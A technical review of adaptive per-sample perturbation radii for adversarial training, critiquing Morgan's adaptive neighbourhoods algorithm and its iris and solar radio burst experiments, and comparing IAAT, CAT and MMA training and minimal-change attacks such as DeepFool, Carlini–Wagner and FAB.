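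Suppose two points of different classes are 0.3 apart, and neither has any neighbours of its own class. Both have a density of 1. The algorithm visits the first point, finds no contact because both radii are zero, and increases its radius to exp(−1), or about 0.37. The ball around it now contains the second point. When the algorithm visits the second point, it finds contact and leaves that point's radius at zero. In the next round, it also stops expanding the first ball, but does not shrink it.

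The final radii are 0.37 and 0. If the algorithm had visited the points in the opposite order, the radii would be 0 and 0.37. There is no reason in the data to prefer either result. Adversarial training with these radii could train the model to predict one data point's label at the exact location of the other, which the method is supposed to prevent.

Updating both radii together would remove the dependence on order but would make the overlap worse, with a radius of 0.37 around each point. Limiting each step to the remaining gap would prevent overlap, but the first point visited would get the entire 0.3. A fairer version would calculate every step from the radii at the start of the round and limit each step to half the gap to the nearest ball of another class. Both points would then get 0.15, the same as under Chowdhury and Urner's rule with c = 1/2.

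Smaller steps also help, as long as they don't shrink so fast that the balls stop growing too early. If all balls grew slowly and at the same speed, the balls around two isolated points would meet halfway between them.

Even then, growing balls would not always produce the same radii as half the other-class distance. Suppose three points lie on a line, with an A at 0, a B at 1 and another A at 1.2. Half the other-class distance is 0.5 for the first A and 0.1 for the other two points. If the balls grow slowly and equally, those of the B and the second A stop each other at a radius of 0.1, while the first A's ball keeps growing until it reaches the B's ball at a radius of 0.9. The balls do not overlap, so no input gets two labels. But everything between 0.5 and 0.9 is closer to the B than to the first A, and some of it may well belong to class B. Extending the ball into this empty space requires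 good evidence about the true class boundary, and here there are no data between 0 and 1.

The choice of attack can also bring back conflicts that the algorithm avoids. The algorithm measures Euclidean distance, but Morgan uses the resulting radii in FGSM and PGD, which usually have an ℓ∞ limit. For example, points of different classes at (0, 0) and (1, 1) are 1.41 apart, so balls of radius 0.707 around them just touch. With an ℓ∞ limit, the balls become squares that extend 0.707 in each direction, and these overlap because they extend more than 0.5. Measuring the distances between points with the ℓ∞ norm would solve this.

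### Kernel width and dataset size

Morgan says only that the kernel width must be suitably chosen. The width has a very large effect because it changes the density, which appears in an exponent. The next table shows a point with ten neighbours of its own class, all at distance 1, and no points from other classes nearby.

| γ | Weight of each neighbour | Density | Final radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 10.95 | 0.000018 |
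| 1 | 0.707 | 8.07 | 0.00031 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 2.00 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

The data are the same in every row, but the radius changes by a factor of almost 30,000. With a very narrow kernel, every point has a density near 1, so the algorithm no longer distinguishes sparse regions from dense ones. With a very wide kernel, every point's density is close to the size of its class.

Dataset size affects the radius for the same reason. At γ = 1, increasing the neighbours from 10 to 20 divides the radius by about 1,200. At 64 neighbours, the density passes 46.05 and the radius becomes zero.

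On CIFAR-10, every training image gets a radius of zero if γ = 1 and pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Two images can be at most √3,072 apart, or about 55.4, so each of the other 4,999 training images in a class has a weight of at least 0.018. Every image therefore has a density of at least 91, which is too high for a positive radius. For a radius to be positive, the average weight must be below about 0.009, which means a typical γr above 110.

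Dividing the density by the number of points in the class would remove most of the dependence on dataset size. Densities would then lie between 0 and 1, and the printed rule would give a radius of 1.5 at a density of 0.5 and 9.5 at 0.1. The radii would still be larger in sparse regions.

The algorithm also depends on the data's units, because it adds the growth step, a pure number, to a length. Suppose someone converts a table of flower measurements from centimetres to millimetres and divides γ by ten, so the densities stay the same. The largest possible radius then changes from 0.58 centimetres to 0.58 millimetres, a tenth of its former size relative to the data. Multiplying each step by a typical distance between data points would fix this.

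Morgan's results suggest that the experiments used either a very narrow kernel or a different growth rule. He reports that some radii for the iris dataset exceeded 0.1, which requires a density below 2.4 under the printed formula. With about 50 flowers in each class, the other flowers would need an average weight of about 0.03, which corresponds to a γr of more than 30.

### The released package

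Morgan, Paiement and colleagues released a Python package with the same title as their paper. Its main function, epsilon_expand, takes the data and their integer class labels and returns one radius for each data point. With an optional setting, the function returns the radii from every round, so users can plot the expansion.

The function has a parameter that the printed algorithm lacks, an initial step size that defaults to 10⁻⁷. Its reference page, Adaptive Neighbourhoods' *API*, advises keeping this value small enough that the balls do not overlap points of other classes before the density information adjusts the growth. The parameter gives users a way to avoid this problem, which arises with the two points 0.3 apart.

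The reference page does not give the formula that combines the step size with the density. Multiplying each printed step by 10⁻⁷ would limit every radius to 5.8 × 10⁻⁸, which is too small to be useful for most data, so the package probably combines step size and density differently. It is therefore unclear whether the package reverses the effect of density, as the printed rule does. Users can check by running the package on a dataset with one dense and one sparse cluster, both far from any other class, and comparing the radii.

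The default kernel is also unclear. The description calls it an inverse multiquadric, but the function is named inverse_quadric. That name usually refers to 1/(1 + (γr)²), which has no square root and falls much faster. At γr = 3 it is 0.10, while the inverse multiquadric is 0.32. The name may be an abbreviation, but anyone reproducing the results needs to know which kernel the code uses. Users can also supply their own function.

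### The cost of checking every pair

The density calculation compares each point with the rest of its class, and the contact check compares it with every point in the other classes. Together, they cover all pairs, as an exact search for the distances to other classes does. On CIFAR-10, each of the 50,000 training images is checked against 45,000 images from other classes, so a full round takes 2.25 billion checks.

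The printed algorithm finishes within 47 rounds, because the density is at least 1 and exp(−47) is below the stopping threshold. For CIFAR-10, that means about 106 billion checks in the worst case. Each check is fast if the program has stored the distances, which takes about 5 gigabytes at four bytes per pair. Recalculating the distances in every round would take far longer, because each involves 3,072 pixel values. A growth rule with very small steps would need more rounds. The documentation's page on algorithmic performance has no timings.

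Most of these checks are unnecessary. No radius under the printed rule can exceed 0.582, so two balls can meet only if their centres are less than about 1.16 apart. A program could find all such pairs once with a spatial index and ignore the rest. On CIFAR-10 there would be nothing to check, since Kienitz and colleagues measured the smallest Euclidean distance between images of different classes as 2.75. The radii would then depend only on density, not on the positions of other classes.

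Like that search, the algorithm needs to run only once unless the data change. A new point alters the density of every point in its class and may block existing balls of other classes, so the program generally has to recalculate the radii from the start.

### Adding the complexity of the boundary

Morgan lists density and the geometric complexity of the class boundaries as the two properties that should determine the radii. In the algorithm, boundary complexity affects the radii only when two balls meet. A point beside a smooth boundary and a point beside a jagged one get the same radius if they have the same density and the same distances to other classes.

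Morgan suggests that future work could include boundary complexity in the growth step, for example with measures that Ho and Basu published in 2002. One of those measures connects all the data points with the shortest possible network of lines and counts the points linked directly to a point in another class. A high count suggests that the classes are intertwined or that the boundary winds through the data.

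Such a measure gives one number for a whole dataset. Adding it unchanged to the growth step would slow every ball by the same rule, whether the nearby boundary is jagged or smooth. The algorithm would need a local version, such as the share of a point's nearest neighbours that are directly connected to another class.

A local measure would also be less reliable where data are sparse, because a jagged boundary can look straight when there are few points, which is why Morgan advises caution there. The measure could refine the radii where data are dense, but it could not replace a growth rule that correctly reduces them where data are sparse.

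## Results of adaptive neighbourhoods on iris flowers and solar radio bursts

Morgan tested the algorithm's radii on a small table of iris measurements and on images of solar radio signals. In both experiments, he compared attacks that use one fixed radius with the same attacks using a separate radius for each data point, then trained models against each version. The separate radii made most attacks stronger, but they brought little reliable benefit in training and may have done harm on the solar data.

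### Putting the radii into three attacks

FGSM and PGD need only a small change to use each data point's own radius instead of the shared ε. Morgan kept PGD's step size at 2/255, or about 0.008, for every point. A point with a radius of 0.005 then reaches its limit in one step, while a point with a radius of 0.5 needs at least 64. Making each step a fixed fraction of the radius, such as the quarter used by Mądry and colleagues, would treat the points more evenly.

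Morgan also used Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an attack without a radius. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, designed it for models that make many predictions about one image. An object detector, for instance, proposes hundreds of boxes that may contain an object and classifies each of them. DAG assigns every box a wrong target label and then repeats three steps:

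1. Find the boxes that the detector still classifies correctly.
2. Add up the gradients that lower the correct label's score and raise the target label's score for those boxes.
3. Scale the sum so that its largest entry has size γ, and add it to the image.

The attack stops when no correctly classified box is left or when it reaches an iteration limit, which Xie and colleagues set to 150 for detectors. Their perturbations stayed small because the attack usually succeeded early, after an average of 47 iterations on one detector and 41 on another. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) lists the inputs of the version that attacks pixel labels, none of which limits the total change: a step size, an iteration limit and a success threshold, which the released code sets to 99% of pixels.

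Morgan writes that he replaced the limits of all three attacks with the per-sample radii, but DAG has no such limit to replace. He may have used each radius as the step size γ, which was 0.07 in his standard version, or he may have clipped the total change. Clipping should weaken DAG, but his modified version was stronger, so he more likely changed the step size. In that case the radius did not limit the total change, because up to 200 steps of that size could add up.

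### Iris flowers

The Iris dataset gives the length and width of the petals and sepals of 150 flowers from three species. Morgan trained a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons to identify the species. He used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the flowers into ten groups of 15, trains a network on nine groups and tests it on the tenth, leaving out a different group each time.

The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the species. Precision is the share of flowers assigned to a species that really belong to it, and recall is the share of a species' flowers that the network assigns to it. Because the species are equally common, 1 − F1 is close to the error rate, and a difference of 0.01 corresponds to one or two flowers.

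The fixed radius was 0.1, and PGD took 100 steps. Adversarial training gave equal weight to the losses on the original and altered flowers. Morgan also trained a network on random noise limited by the per-sample radii.

| Training | No attack | FGSM, fixed radius | PGD, fixed radius | FGSM, per-sample radii | PGD, per-sample radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.975 | 0.928 | 0.857 | 0.776 | 0.846 |
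| FGSM, fixed radius | 0.981 | 0.941 | 0.847 | 0.787 | 0.845 |
| PGD, fixed radius | 0.987 | 0.946 | 0.868 | 0.851 | 0.876 |
| Random noise, per-sample radii | 0.994 | 0.927 | 0.827 | 0.794 | 0.845 |
| FGSM, per-sample radii | 0.994 | 0.941 | 0.842 | 0.814 | 0.859 |
| PGD, per-sample radii | 0.994 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.868 | 0.875 |

Against the ordinary network, per-sample radii made FGSM much stronger. F1 fell from 0.928 to 0.776, or roughly 34 misclassified flowers instead of 11. Chance differences between the folds would explain only a far smaller drop. Under PGD, F1 fell only from 0.857 to 0.846, or about two more errors. Morgan attributes the stronger attacks to some per-sample radii exceeding 0.1, which lets an attack move those flowers farther.

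FGSM beats PGD when both use per-sample radii, which is odd because PGD searches the same region in many steps and should do at least about as well. PGD's steps are large enough to cover the region, since 100 steps of 2/255 can change a measurement by 0.78 and the printed growth rule never produces a radius above 0.58. PGD can get stuck at a poor local maximum, but a gap of about ten flowers is large for such a small network. The code may have applied the radii differently in the two attacks.

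On unaltered flowers, F1 was 0.975 with ordinary training, 0.987 with fixed-radius PGD and 0.994 with each of the three per-sample methods. These scores correspond to about four, two and one misclassified flowers. Per-sample random noise did as well as per-sample FGSM and PGD, so the small gain did not depend on searching for adversarial examples.

The largest gain that Morgan reports for adversarial training is under fixed-radius PGD, where F1 rises from 0.868 after fixed-radius training to 0.947 after per-sample training. The second value is doubtful because its mean and standard deviation, 0.9472 and 0.0642, are identical to those in the neighbouring cell for FGSM. The two attacks could have fooled the network on exactly the same flowers, but a copying error is more likely, because in every other row F1 is 0.07 to 0.10 lower under fixed-radius PGD than under fixed-radius FGSM.

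Without that cell, nine comparisons remain between per-sample and fixed-radius training with the same attack. Per-sample training does better in six, by at most 0.027, and slightly worse in three. These differences could easily be due to chance. Each fold has only 15 flowers, so one error lowers its F1 by about 0.07, and the standard deviations across folds for the largest difference are 0.08 and 0.11. Morgan could have removed some of the noise by comparing the two methods fold by fold, but he gives only averages and standard deviations.

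The radii may also have carried information from the test flowers into training. Morgan describes applying the algorithm to the whole dataset. If he did so before dividing it into folds, a training flower's ball could have stopped growing because it met the ball of a test flower from another species. Calculating the radii within each fold, from the training flowers alone, would prevent this.

### Solar radio bursts

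For a larger test, Morgan trained a detector to find Type II solar radio bursts in spectrograms, images of radio signal strength by time and frequency. Jenkins, Paiement and colleagues explain in *Detection and parameter estimation of type II solar radio bursts* that these bursts indicate shocks, often from eruptions called coronal mass ejections. A burst's start time, intensity and other properties are related to those of the eruption. Bursts are hard to detect because their frequency drifts at a rate that depends on the frequency itself, so they look different in different parts of the spectrum.

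The data come from the Wind spacecraft, which lies between the Earth and the Sun. Morgan used 511 spectrograms for training and 220 for testing. About a third contain Type II bursts, a third belong to a category for the more conspicuous Type III bursts, and a third show only background. The detector was Faster R-CNN, a network that proposes boxes, classifies them and adjusts their edges. Morgan used FGSM and PGD to attack the combined loss for these tasks, with a fixed radius of 0.1 in the standard versions and 40 steps for PGD. Morgan trained each detector ten times and averaged the results.

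The experiment uses two scores, F1 and intersection over union (IoU). For F1, a predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps a true box at all. IoU measures how closely the boxes match by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover.

Without an attack, the ordinary detector had an F1 of 0.568 and an IoU of 0.611. Per-sample radii lowered both scores further for all three attacks:

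| Attack on the ordinary detector | F1, standard attack | F1, per-sample radii | IoU, standard attack | IoU, per-sample radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.589 | 0.527 |
| PGD | 0.198 | 0.105 | 0.438 | 0.318 |
| DAG | 0.399 | 0.251 | 0.556 | 0.485 |

Morgan does not report the radii for this dataset, so readers cannot tell how much larger than 0.1 they were. He also does not say which class labels he used to calculate them. The algorithm needs one label per spectrogram, but one of his example images contains both a Type II and a Type III burst.

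Adversarial training with FGSM failed badly against PGD. The detector trained at the fixed radius had an F1 of 0.458 under the FGSM attack used in training, but 0.178 under FGSM with per-sample radii. Training with per-sample radii raised that second score to 0.462. Under fixed-radius PGD, however, the two adversarially trained detectors scored only 0.013 and 0.007, compared with 0.198 for the ordinary detector. Teymourian and colleagues saw a similar failure on tissue images.

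Training with PGD worked better, but the per-sample version had the lower F1 in every test. Morgan did not train against DAG because it took too long.

| Attack during testing | F1, fixed-radius PGD training | F1, per-sample PGD training | IoU, fixed-radius PGD training | IoU, per-sample PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.364 | 0.681 | 0.678 |
| FGSM, fixed radius | 0.425 | 0.359 | 0.676 | 0.673 |
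| FGSM, per-sample radii | 0.379 | 0.330 | 0.658 | 0.655 |
| PGD, fixed radius | 0.391 | 0.339 | 0.665 | 0.663 |
| PGD, per-sample radii | 0.359 | 0.324 | 0.645 | 0.648 |
| DAG, standard | 0.378 | 0.330 | 0.636 | 0.639 |
| DAG, per-sample radii | 0.259 | 0.212 | 0.565 | 0.565 |

The per-sample detector has the lower F1 even under the per-sample PGD attack it was trained against. The attack reduces its F1 by a smaller proportion, 11% compared with 15%, but it starts from a lower score.

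The differences in F1 range from 0.035 to 0.066, but their size is uncertain. The table has no standard deviations, but elsewhere Morgan reports one of 0.071 for ten trainings of the ordinary detector. If the PGD-trained detectors vary as much, the difference between two averages of ten has a standard error of about 0.03. The seven rows are also not independent, because they test the same detectors. In the experiment where Morgan reports the standard deviation, the ordinary detector's average F1 was 0.468, which is 0.1 lower than the figure here. The results are therefore weak evidence that per-sample training is worse, and they don't suggest that it is better.

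Larger radii could explain a lower F1, since training against stronger attacks often reduces accuracy. Wrong labels could also explain it. Parts of real Type II bursts can be very faint, and a large enough perturbation may hide them completely, but training would still require the detector to find them.

### What the overlap score measures

Morgan notes that adversarial training lowered F1 but raised IoU from 0.611 to about 0.68 on unattacked images. He concludes that the detectors missed more bursts but placed their boxes better when they found one, though his other results suggest a different explanation.

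In a separate test of a detector without adversarial training, IoU averaged 0.674 over all images but only 0.248 over those with Type II bursts. The other two thirds of the images must therefore have averaged about 0.89, even though they contain no true box to overlap. Presumably an image without a Type II burst scores 1 when the detector draws no box, so a detector that never drew a box would have an IoU of about 0.66.

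The higher IoU after adversarial training may therefore come mostly from fewer false boxes on images without a Type II burst. The nearly equal IoUs for the two kinds of PGD training are also little evidence of how well either detector locates bursts.

The final detector in the thesis fits this explanation. Morgan first added artificial noise, faded bursts and extra Type III bursts to the training images, then trained the detector on FGSM examples with per-sample radii. The second step raised IoU over all images from 0.628 to 0.671 but lowered it on images with Type II bursts from 0.281 to 0.274.

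F1 rose from 0.562 to 0.577 with adversarial training, while recall fell from 0.715 to 0.626. An earlier detector without a neural network had an F1 of 0.341, so most of the improvement came before adversarial training. Adversarial training also made the results more consistent, cutting the standard deviation of F1 from 0.097 to 0.008. Morgan did not test fixed-radius FGSM at this stage, so neither improvement can be attributed to the per-sample radii. He also did not report how the final detector performed under attack.

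### A Euclidean radius used as an ℓ∞ limit

Some of the attacks' extra strength may come from using the algorithm's Euclidean radii as ℓ∞ limits. Each flower has four measurements, so unless part of the gradient is zero, FGSM moves it a Euclidean distance of √4 = 2 times its radius, well outside the ball that the algorithm constructed.

Adversarial training can mislabel flowers near another species. Suppose two flowers of different species are 0.6 apart and their balls meet halfway, so each has a radius of 0.3. FGSM moves a flower by 0.6, the full distance to the other flower. If it moves the flower straight towards the other one, the altered measurements match the other flower's exactly, but adversarial training keeps the original label.

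PGD can also leave the ball, because in four dimensions the ball fills only 31% of the cube that PGD searches. The problem grows with the number of input values. For a spectrogram with 10,000 values, the corners of the cube are 100 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball is.

The mismatch also distorts the comparison with the fixed radius. A fixed ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 allows a flower to move a Euclidean distance of up to 0.2, so a flower with a Euclidean radius of 0.15 should move less than the fixed limit allows. But when 0.15 is used as an ℓ∞ limit, the flower can move up to 0.3.

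Morgan does not say whether he corrected for this. Dividing the Euclidean radii by √d would keep the whole cube inside the ball, but would make the limits very small for images. For Iris, only flowers with a radius above 0.2 would then get a limit larger than the fixed 0.1. A version of PGD that projects onto the Euclidean ball could use the whole ball without leaving it.

### Shuffling the radii

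Even with the right norm, the comparisons would not show whether the results come from the size of the radii or from how they are matched to the data points. An attack with a larger average radius will usually succeed more often, even if the radii have nothing to do with the data. The comparisons lack a control that randomly shuffles the radii among the data points, which would keep their average and spread the same and change only which point gets which radius.

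Xie and colleagues ran a similar control for perturbations. DAG reduced one detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 69.1% to 5.9%. When they randomly rearranged the rows and columns of the same perturbations, the score was 68.7%, so the size of the changes did not cause the drop to 5.9%.

Radii that are small near other classes should produce fewer successful attacks than the same radii shuffled, as long as the model's decision boundary is roughly in the right place. Suppose one point is 0.2 from the boundary and another is 1.0 from it. Radii of 0.15 and 0.6 leave both predictions unchanged. If the radii are swapped, the first point can cross the boundary. Morgan treats the higher success rate as evidence that the method works, but poorly placed radii would also produce one.

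A more useful comparison would be to train one network with each point's own radius, a second with the same radii shuffled among the points, and a third with a fixed radius equal to their average. Testing all three on clean data and against the same set of attacks would show whether matching each radius to its point helps. The fixed-radius network should also be tuned. Morgan tried only 0.1 and acknowledges that other settings might improve the results with or without per-sample radii, whereas Chowdhury and Urner compared their method with the best of several fixed radii.

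It would help to shuffle the radii within each species as well as across the whole dataset. Setosa is clearly separate from the other two species, so much of any benefit might come from giving its flowers a larger radius. If shuffling within species makes no difference, one radius per species would be enough.

None of these comparisons would test whether the altered points keep their true class, which the radii were originally meant to ensure. With synthetic data whose true class boundary is known, the wrong labels under each set of radii could be counted directly.

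The Iris control would be quick to run, since shuffling the radii from the Adaptive Neighbourhoods package takes one line of code. Ordinary training of the solar detector took about an hour on one graphics card, so the solar control's ten trainings with 40-step PGD could take around 400 hours for each set of radii.

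## Finding each radius by attacking the model during training

Morgan's algorithm and Chowdhury and Urner's rule set the radii from the data before training begins. Three methods from 2018 to 2020 instead attack each training image as the model learns and set that image's radius by how large a change the model withstands. The radius therefore depends on the model's decision boundary, which moves during training and may be far from the true class boundary.

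### Attacks that look for the smallest change

PGD searches within a given radius for the input with the highest loss. To measure the distance to the decision boundary, an attack must instead search for the smallest change that alters the prediction.

For a linear classifier, this distance has an exact formula. Suppose a model predicts A when f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 is positive and B when it is negative. At the point (2, 1.5), f is 2. The gradient is (3, 4), which has a Euclidean length of 5, so the boundary is 2/5 = 0.4 away. Under an ℓ∞ limit, both coordinates can change by the full amount, so f can fall by 3 + 4 = 7 per unit and the distance is 2/7, or about 0.29.

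In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) apply this formula repeatedly to neural networks. At each step, their attack treats the class scores as linear near the current point. The estimated distance to the boundary between the original class y and another class k is then

|f_k(x) − f_y(x)| / ‖∇f_k(x) − ∇f_y(x)‖₂

DeepFool estimates where the model's decision boundaries are, moves the image to the nearest one, and repeats until the prediction changes. On one CIFAR-10 network, its changes averaged 2.3% of the image's Euclidean length, compared with 12% for FGSM. But DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point it finds, and there may be a closer one in another direction.

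Carlini and Wagner's attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), combines the length of the change and its success in one quantity to minimise:

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

Here g is positive while some class scores higher than the attacker's target class, and zero otherwise. If the constant c is too small, the attack barely changes the image and fails. If c is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes how a search over c finds the smallest successful change.

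The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) uses DeepFool's linear approximation but keeps pulling the search back towards the original image. Croce and Hein (2019) introduced it in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. It works as follows:

1. Approximate the nearest decision boundary by a flat surface.
2. Find the points on this surface nearest to the current point and to the original image, and move to a weighted average of the two.
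3. If the prediction has changed, record the point if it is the closest so far, then move a tenth of the way back towards the original image.
4. After the last round, search the line between the original image and the closest adversarial example for the place where the prediction changes.

Because FAB returns a distance for every image, one run gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every radius.

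All these attacks give only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. A successful change of length 5 proves that the boundary is at most 5 away, but a shorter successful change may exist. Finding the true minimum is NP-hard, and exact methods are too slow for large networks.

The bound can be very loose. Croce and Hein compared the attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five Euclidean radii each. Average robust accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool, 45.1% under Carlini and Wagner's attack and 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts. In the worst case, robust accuracy under DeepFool was 91 percentage points higher than under the best attack. FAB's figure was at most 1.6 points above the best attack's under the Euclidean norm, but under ℓ∞ it was in one case 17 points above it.

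Estimating a lower bound on the distance can show how loose the attack's upper bound is. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) estimates one and finds that, for most of the ImageNet images tested, it is only slightly smaller than the Euclidean distance found by Carlini and Wagner's attack. However, because this lower bound is an estimate, it does not guarantee that there are no closer adversarial examples.

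An attack given more computing time usually finds a smaller change that causes an error. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) point out that adversarial training needs fast attacks because it attacks every image repeatedly. The three training methods therefore use PGD with few steps. If PGD misses a misclassified point close to an image, that image gets too large a radius.

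### Raising or lowering the radius after each attack

The first method comes from *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (IAAT) by Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019). Its radii are ℓ∞ limits measured in brightness steps, so a radius of 8 means 8/255. On CIFAR-10, training starts with 5 or 10 epochs (passes through the training data) at a fixed radius of 8. Without this warm-up, the radii would shrink quickly, because an untrained network's predictions are random.

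After the warm-up, the program updates each image's stored radius ε once per epoch:

1. Run PGD at ε + 1.9. If the model still predicts the correct label, the proposed radius is ε + 1.9.
2. Otherwise, run PGD at ε. If the model is correct this time, the proposed radius is ε.
3. If both attacks succeed, the proposed radius is ε − 1.9.
4. Set the new radius to 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the proposed one.

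The radius can therefore change by at most 0.19 per epoch. A radius that starts at 8 needs at least 43 epochs to fall to zero, and it can rise to at most about 45 in the 195 epochs after the smaller network's warm-up. After updating the radius, the program runs PGD at the new radius and trains on the resulting image. If the model already misclassifies the original image, the program trains on that image unaltered.

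The final radius depends partly on its starting value. Suppose PGD needs a radius of at least 12 to fool the model on some image, and this threshold stays fixed. A radius growing toward 12 stops at about 10.1, because the trial attack at ε + 1.9 then succeeds. A radius shrinking from above 12 stops just below it.

Each image needs two or three attacks per epoch, while ordinary adversarial training needs one. To save time on ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues chose the radii with 10-step attacks and used 30-step attacks only to create the training examples. Training a ResNet-50 still took 92 hours on 64 graphics cards.

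### Growing the radius from zero and softening the label

Customized adversarial training, which Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020) describe in *CAT*, needs only one attack per image. Every radius starts at zero. Each time an image comes up, the program runs PGD with the radius increased by 0.005 (about 1.3 brightness steps). If the attack fails, the program keeps the larger radius, up to a cap of 8/255; otherwise it goes back to the previous one. Either way, it trains on the attacked image, so choosing the radius adds almost no computation.

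CAT never reduces an image's radius. If the model gets worse on an image later in training, CAT only stops increasing the radius, whereas IAAT reduces it. Because of its cap, CAT can give an image a radius below the usual 8/255 but never above it.

CAT's second component changes the labels. Cheng and colleagues argue that a model should be less certain about an image that has moved towards another class. With y as the original label, written as a probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, the new label is

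ỹ = (1 − 10ε) · y + 10ε · u

where u is a random set of class probabilities that add up to 1. At a radius of 0.01, the original label has a weight of 90%. At the cap, its weight is about 69%. (The algorithm as printed multiplies both terms by 1 − 10ε. The resulting probabilities would add up to 2 at a radius of zero, so this is probably a misprint.)

### Training at the smallest successful change

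Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training tries to directly increase the distance from each image to the decision boundary, which Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) call the margin in *MMA Training*. This is difficult because a margin is the result of a search, and it is not obvious how to adjust the model's parameters to increase it.

Their solution is easiest to see in one dimension. Let L(δ, θ) be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, after a change of δ to the input. L is negative when the prediction is correct and zero at the decision boundary, so the margin δ* satisfies L(δ*, θ) = 0. If a parameter θ changes, δ* has to move to keep L at zero, which gives

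dδ*/dθ = −(∂L/∂θ) / (∂L/∂δ), evaluated at δ*

The denominator is positive because L is rising where it crosses zero. Any small parameter change that lowers L at δ* therefore increases the margin. For example, if L = 0.5δ − 2, the margin is 4, and lowering the line by 0.5 increases the margin to 5.

Maximising the margin is thus the same as ordinary adversarial training, except that each image's radius is its own current margin. Ding and colleagues prove that this also holds in many dimensions if the smallest successful change is unique and the functions are smooth. A weaker version of the result holds for common networks that are not smooth.

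By the same argument, training with a fixed radius can shrink the margin if the radius is larger than the margin. If the margin is 4 and the radius is 8, training lowers L at 8, where the model is already wrong. L can rise at 4 at the same time, so the margin may shrink even though the training loss has improved. A radius smaller than the margin is safer because training then increases a lower bound on the margin.

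This would explain why fixed-radius training at 24/255 reached only 10.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to random guessing. When Ding and colleagues increased the radius gradually from zero to 24/255 over the first 50 epochs, clean accuracy reached 58.4%.

For each image that the model classifies correctly, MMA does the following:

1. Run PGD at the image's stored radius and keep the direction of the change.
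2. Search along that direction for the length at which the prediction changes. If the attack succeeded, try shorter lengths; if it failed, try longer ones.
3. Store this length as the new radius.
4. If the length is below a limit d_max, train on the image altered by that amount.

The limit keeps the program from focusing on images whose margins are already large. The search uses a smooth approximation of L that crosses zero slightly closer to the image. Training also includes the original images, because without them the loss became so flat around each image that it was hard to find good directions with PGD. If the model misclassifies an image, the program trains only on the original.

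The search follows a single direction, so the stored length is also only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

### One image under the three rules

The table shows one image's radius, in brightness steps, over six epochs. The second column gives assumed values for the smallest change that fools the model, and each attack succeeds if its radius is at least that large. IAAT has just finished its warm-up at a radius of 8, CAT starts at zero, and d_max for MMA is 32.

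| Epoch | Smallest successful change | IAAT radius | CAT radius | MMA radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 7.81 | 1.28 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 7.62 | 2.55 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 7.62 | 3.83 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 7.81 | 5.10 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 12.0 | 8.00 | 6.38 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 7.81 | 6.38 | 7.0 |

In epoch 3, IAAT's attack at 9.52 succeeds but its attack at 7.62 fails, so the radius stays the same. In epoch 4, the attack at 9.52 fails and the radius rises by 0.19. CAT's radius grows until epoch 6, when the attack at 7.65 succeeds. MMA's radius jumps with every change in the boundary, while IAAT's barely moves. In real training, the three methods would produce different models, so the second column would differ between them.

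### Accuracy compared with a fixed radius

The next table compares each method with fixed-radius training at 8/255, in percent. Robust accuracy is also at 8/255.

| Method | Data and network | Clean, fixed radius | Clean, per-sample radii | Robust, fixed radius | Robust, per-sample radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAAT | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.2 | 87.3 | 42.4 | 41.2 |
| IAAT | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 86.9 | 91.3 | 44.8 | 46.5 |
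| IAAT | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.1 | 63.9 | 19.9 | 17.1 |
| IAAT | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 59.6 | 68.8 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| CAT | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 87.3 | 93.5 | 52.7 | 73.4 |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 85.1 | 84.4 | 46.5 | 47.2 |

Robust accuracy can't be compared between methods because it was measured with different attacks. For the figures shown here, Balaji and colleagues used 1,000 steps of PGD, Cheng and colleagues used 20 steps to evaluate CAT, and Ding and colleagues combined up to 320 attacks on each image, many of them generated using other models.

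IAAT raised clean accuracy by 4 to 9 points and changed robust accuracy by less than 3 points in either direction. (Two other tables in the paper give a clean accuracy of 90.7% for the CIFAR-10 WideResNet.) A smaller fixed radius also improves clean accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues compared IAAT with networks trained at every fixed radius from 1 to 8. IAAT had a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of them.

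The average radius settled near 11, above the usual 8, with some images' radii far above 8 and others below it. This suggests that how the method distributed the radii mattered, not only their overall size. But IAAT also trains on the unaltered version of any image the model misclassifies, which could also improve clean accuracy. Balaji and colleagues did not test this change separately or shuffle the radii among the images.

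The program measures the radii on images that it has trained the model to classify under attack, so an average of 11 also does not mean that the model resists changes of that size on new images. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, robust accuracy was far lower on test images than on training images.

On ImageNet, the fixed radius was 16, and the attacks tried to produce a randomly chosen wrong label. With a ResNet-152, IAAT raised accuracy on unaltered images from 57.3% to 67.4%. Accuracy under attack rose from 54.8% to 59.3% at radius 8 but fell from 40.4% to 27.9% at radius 16.

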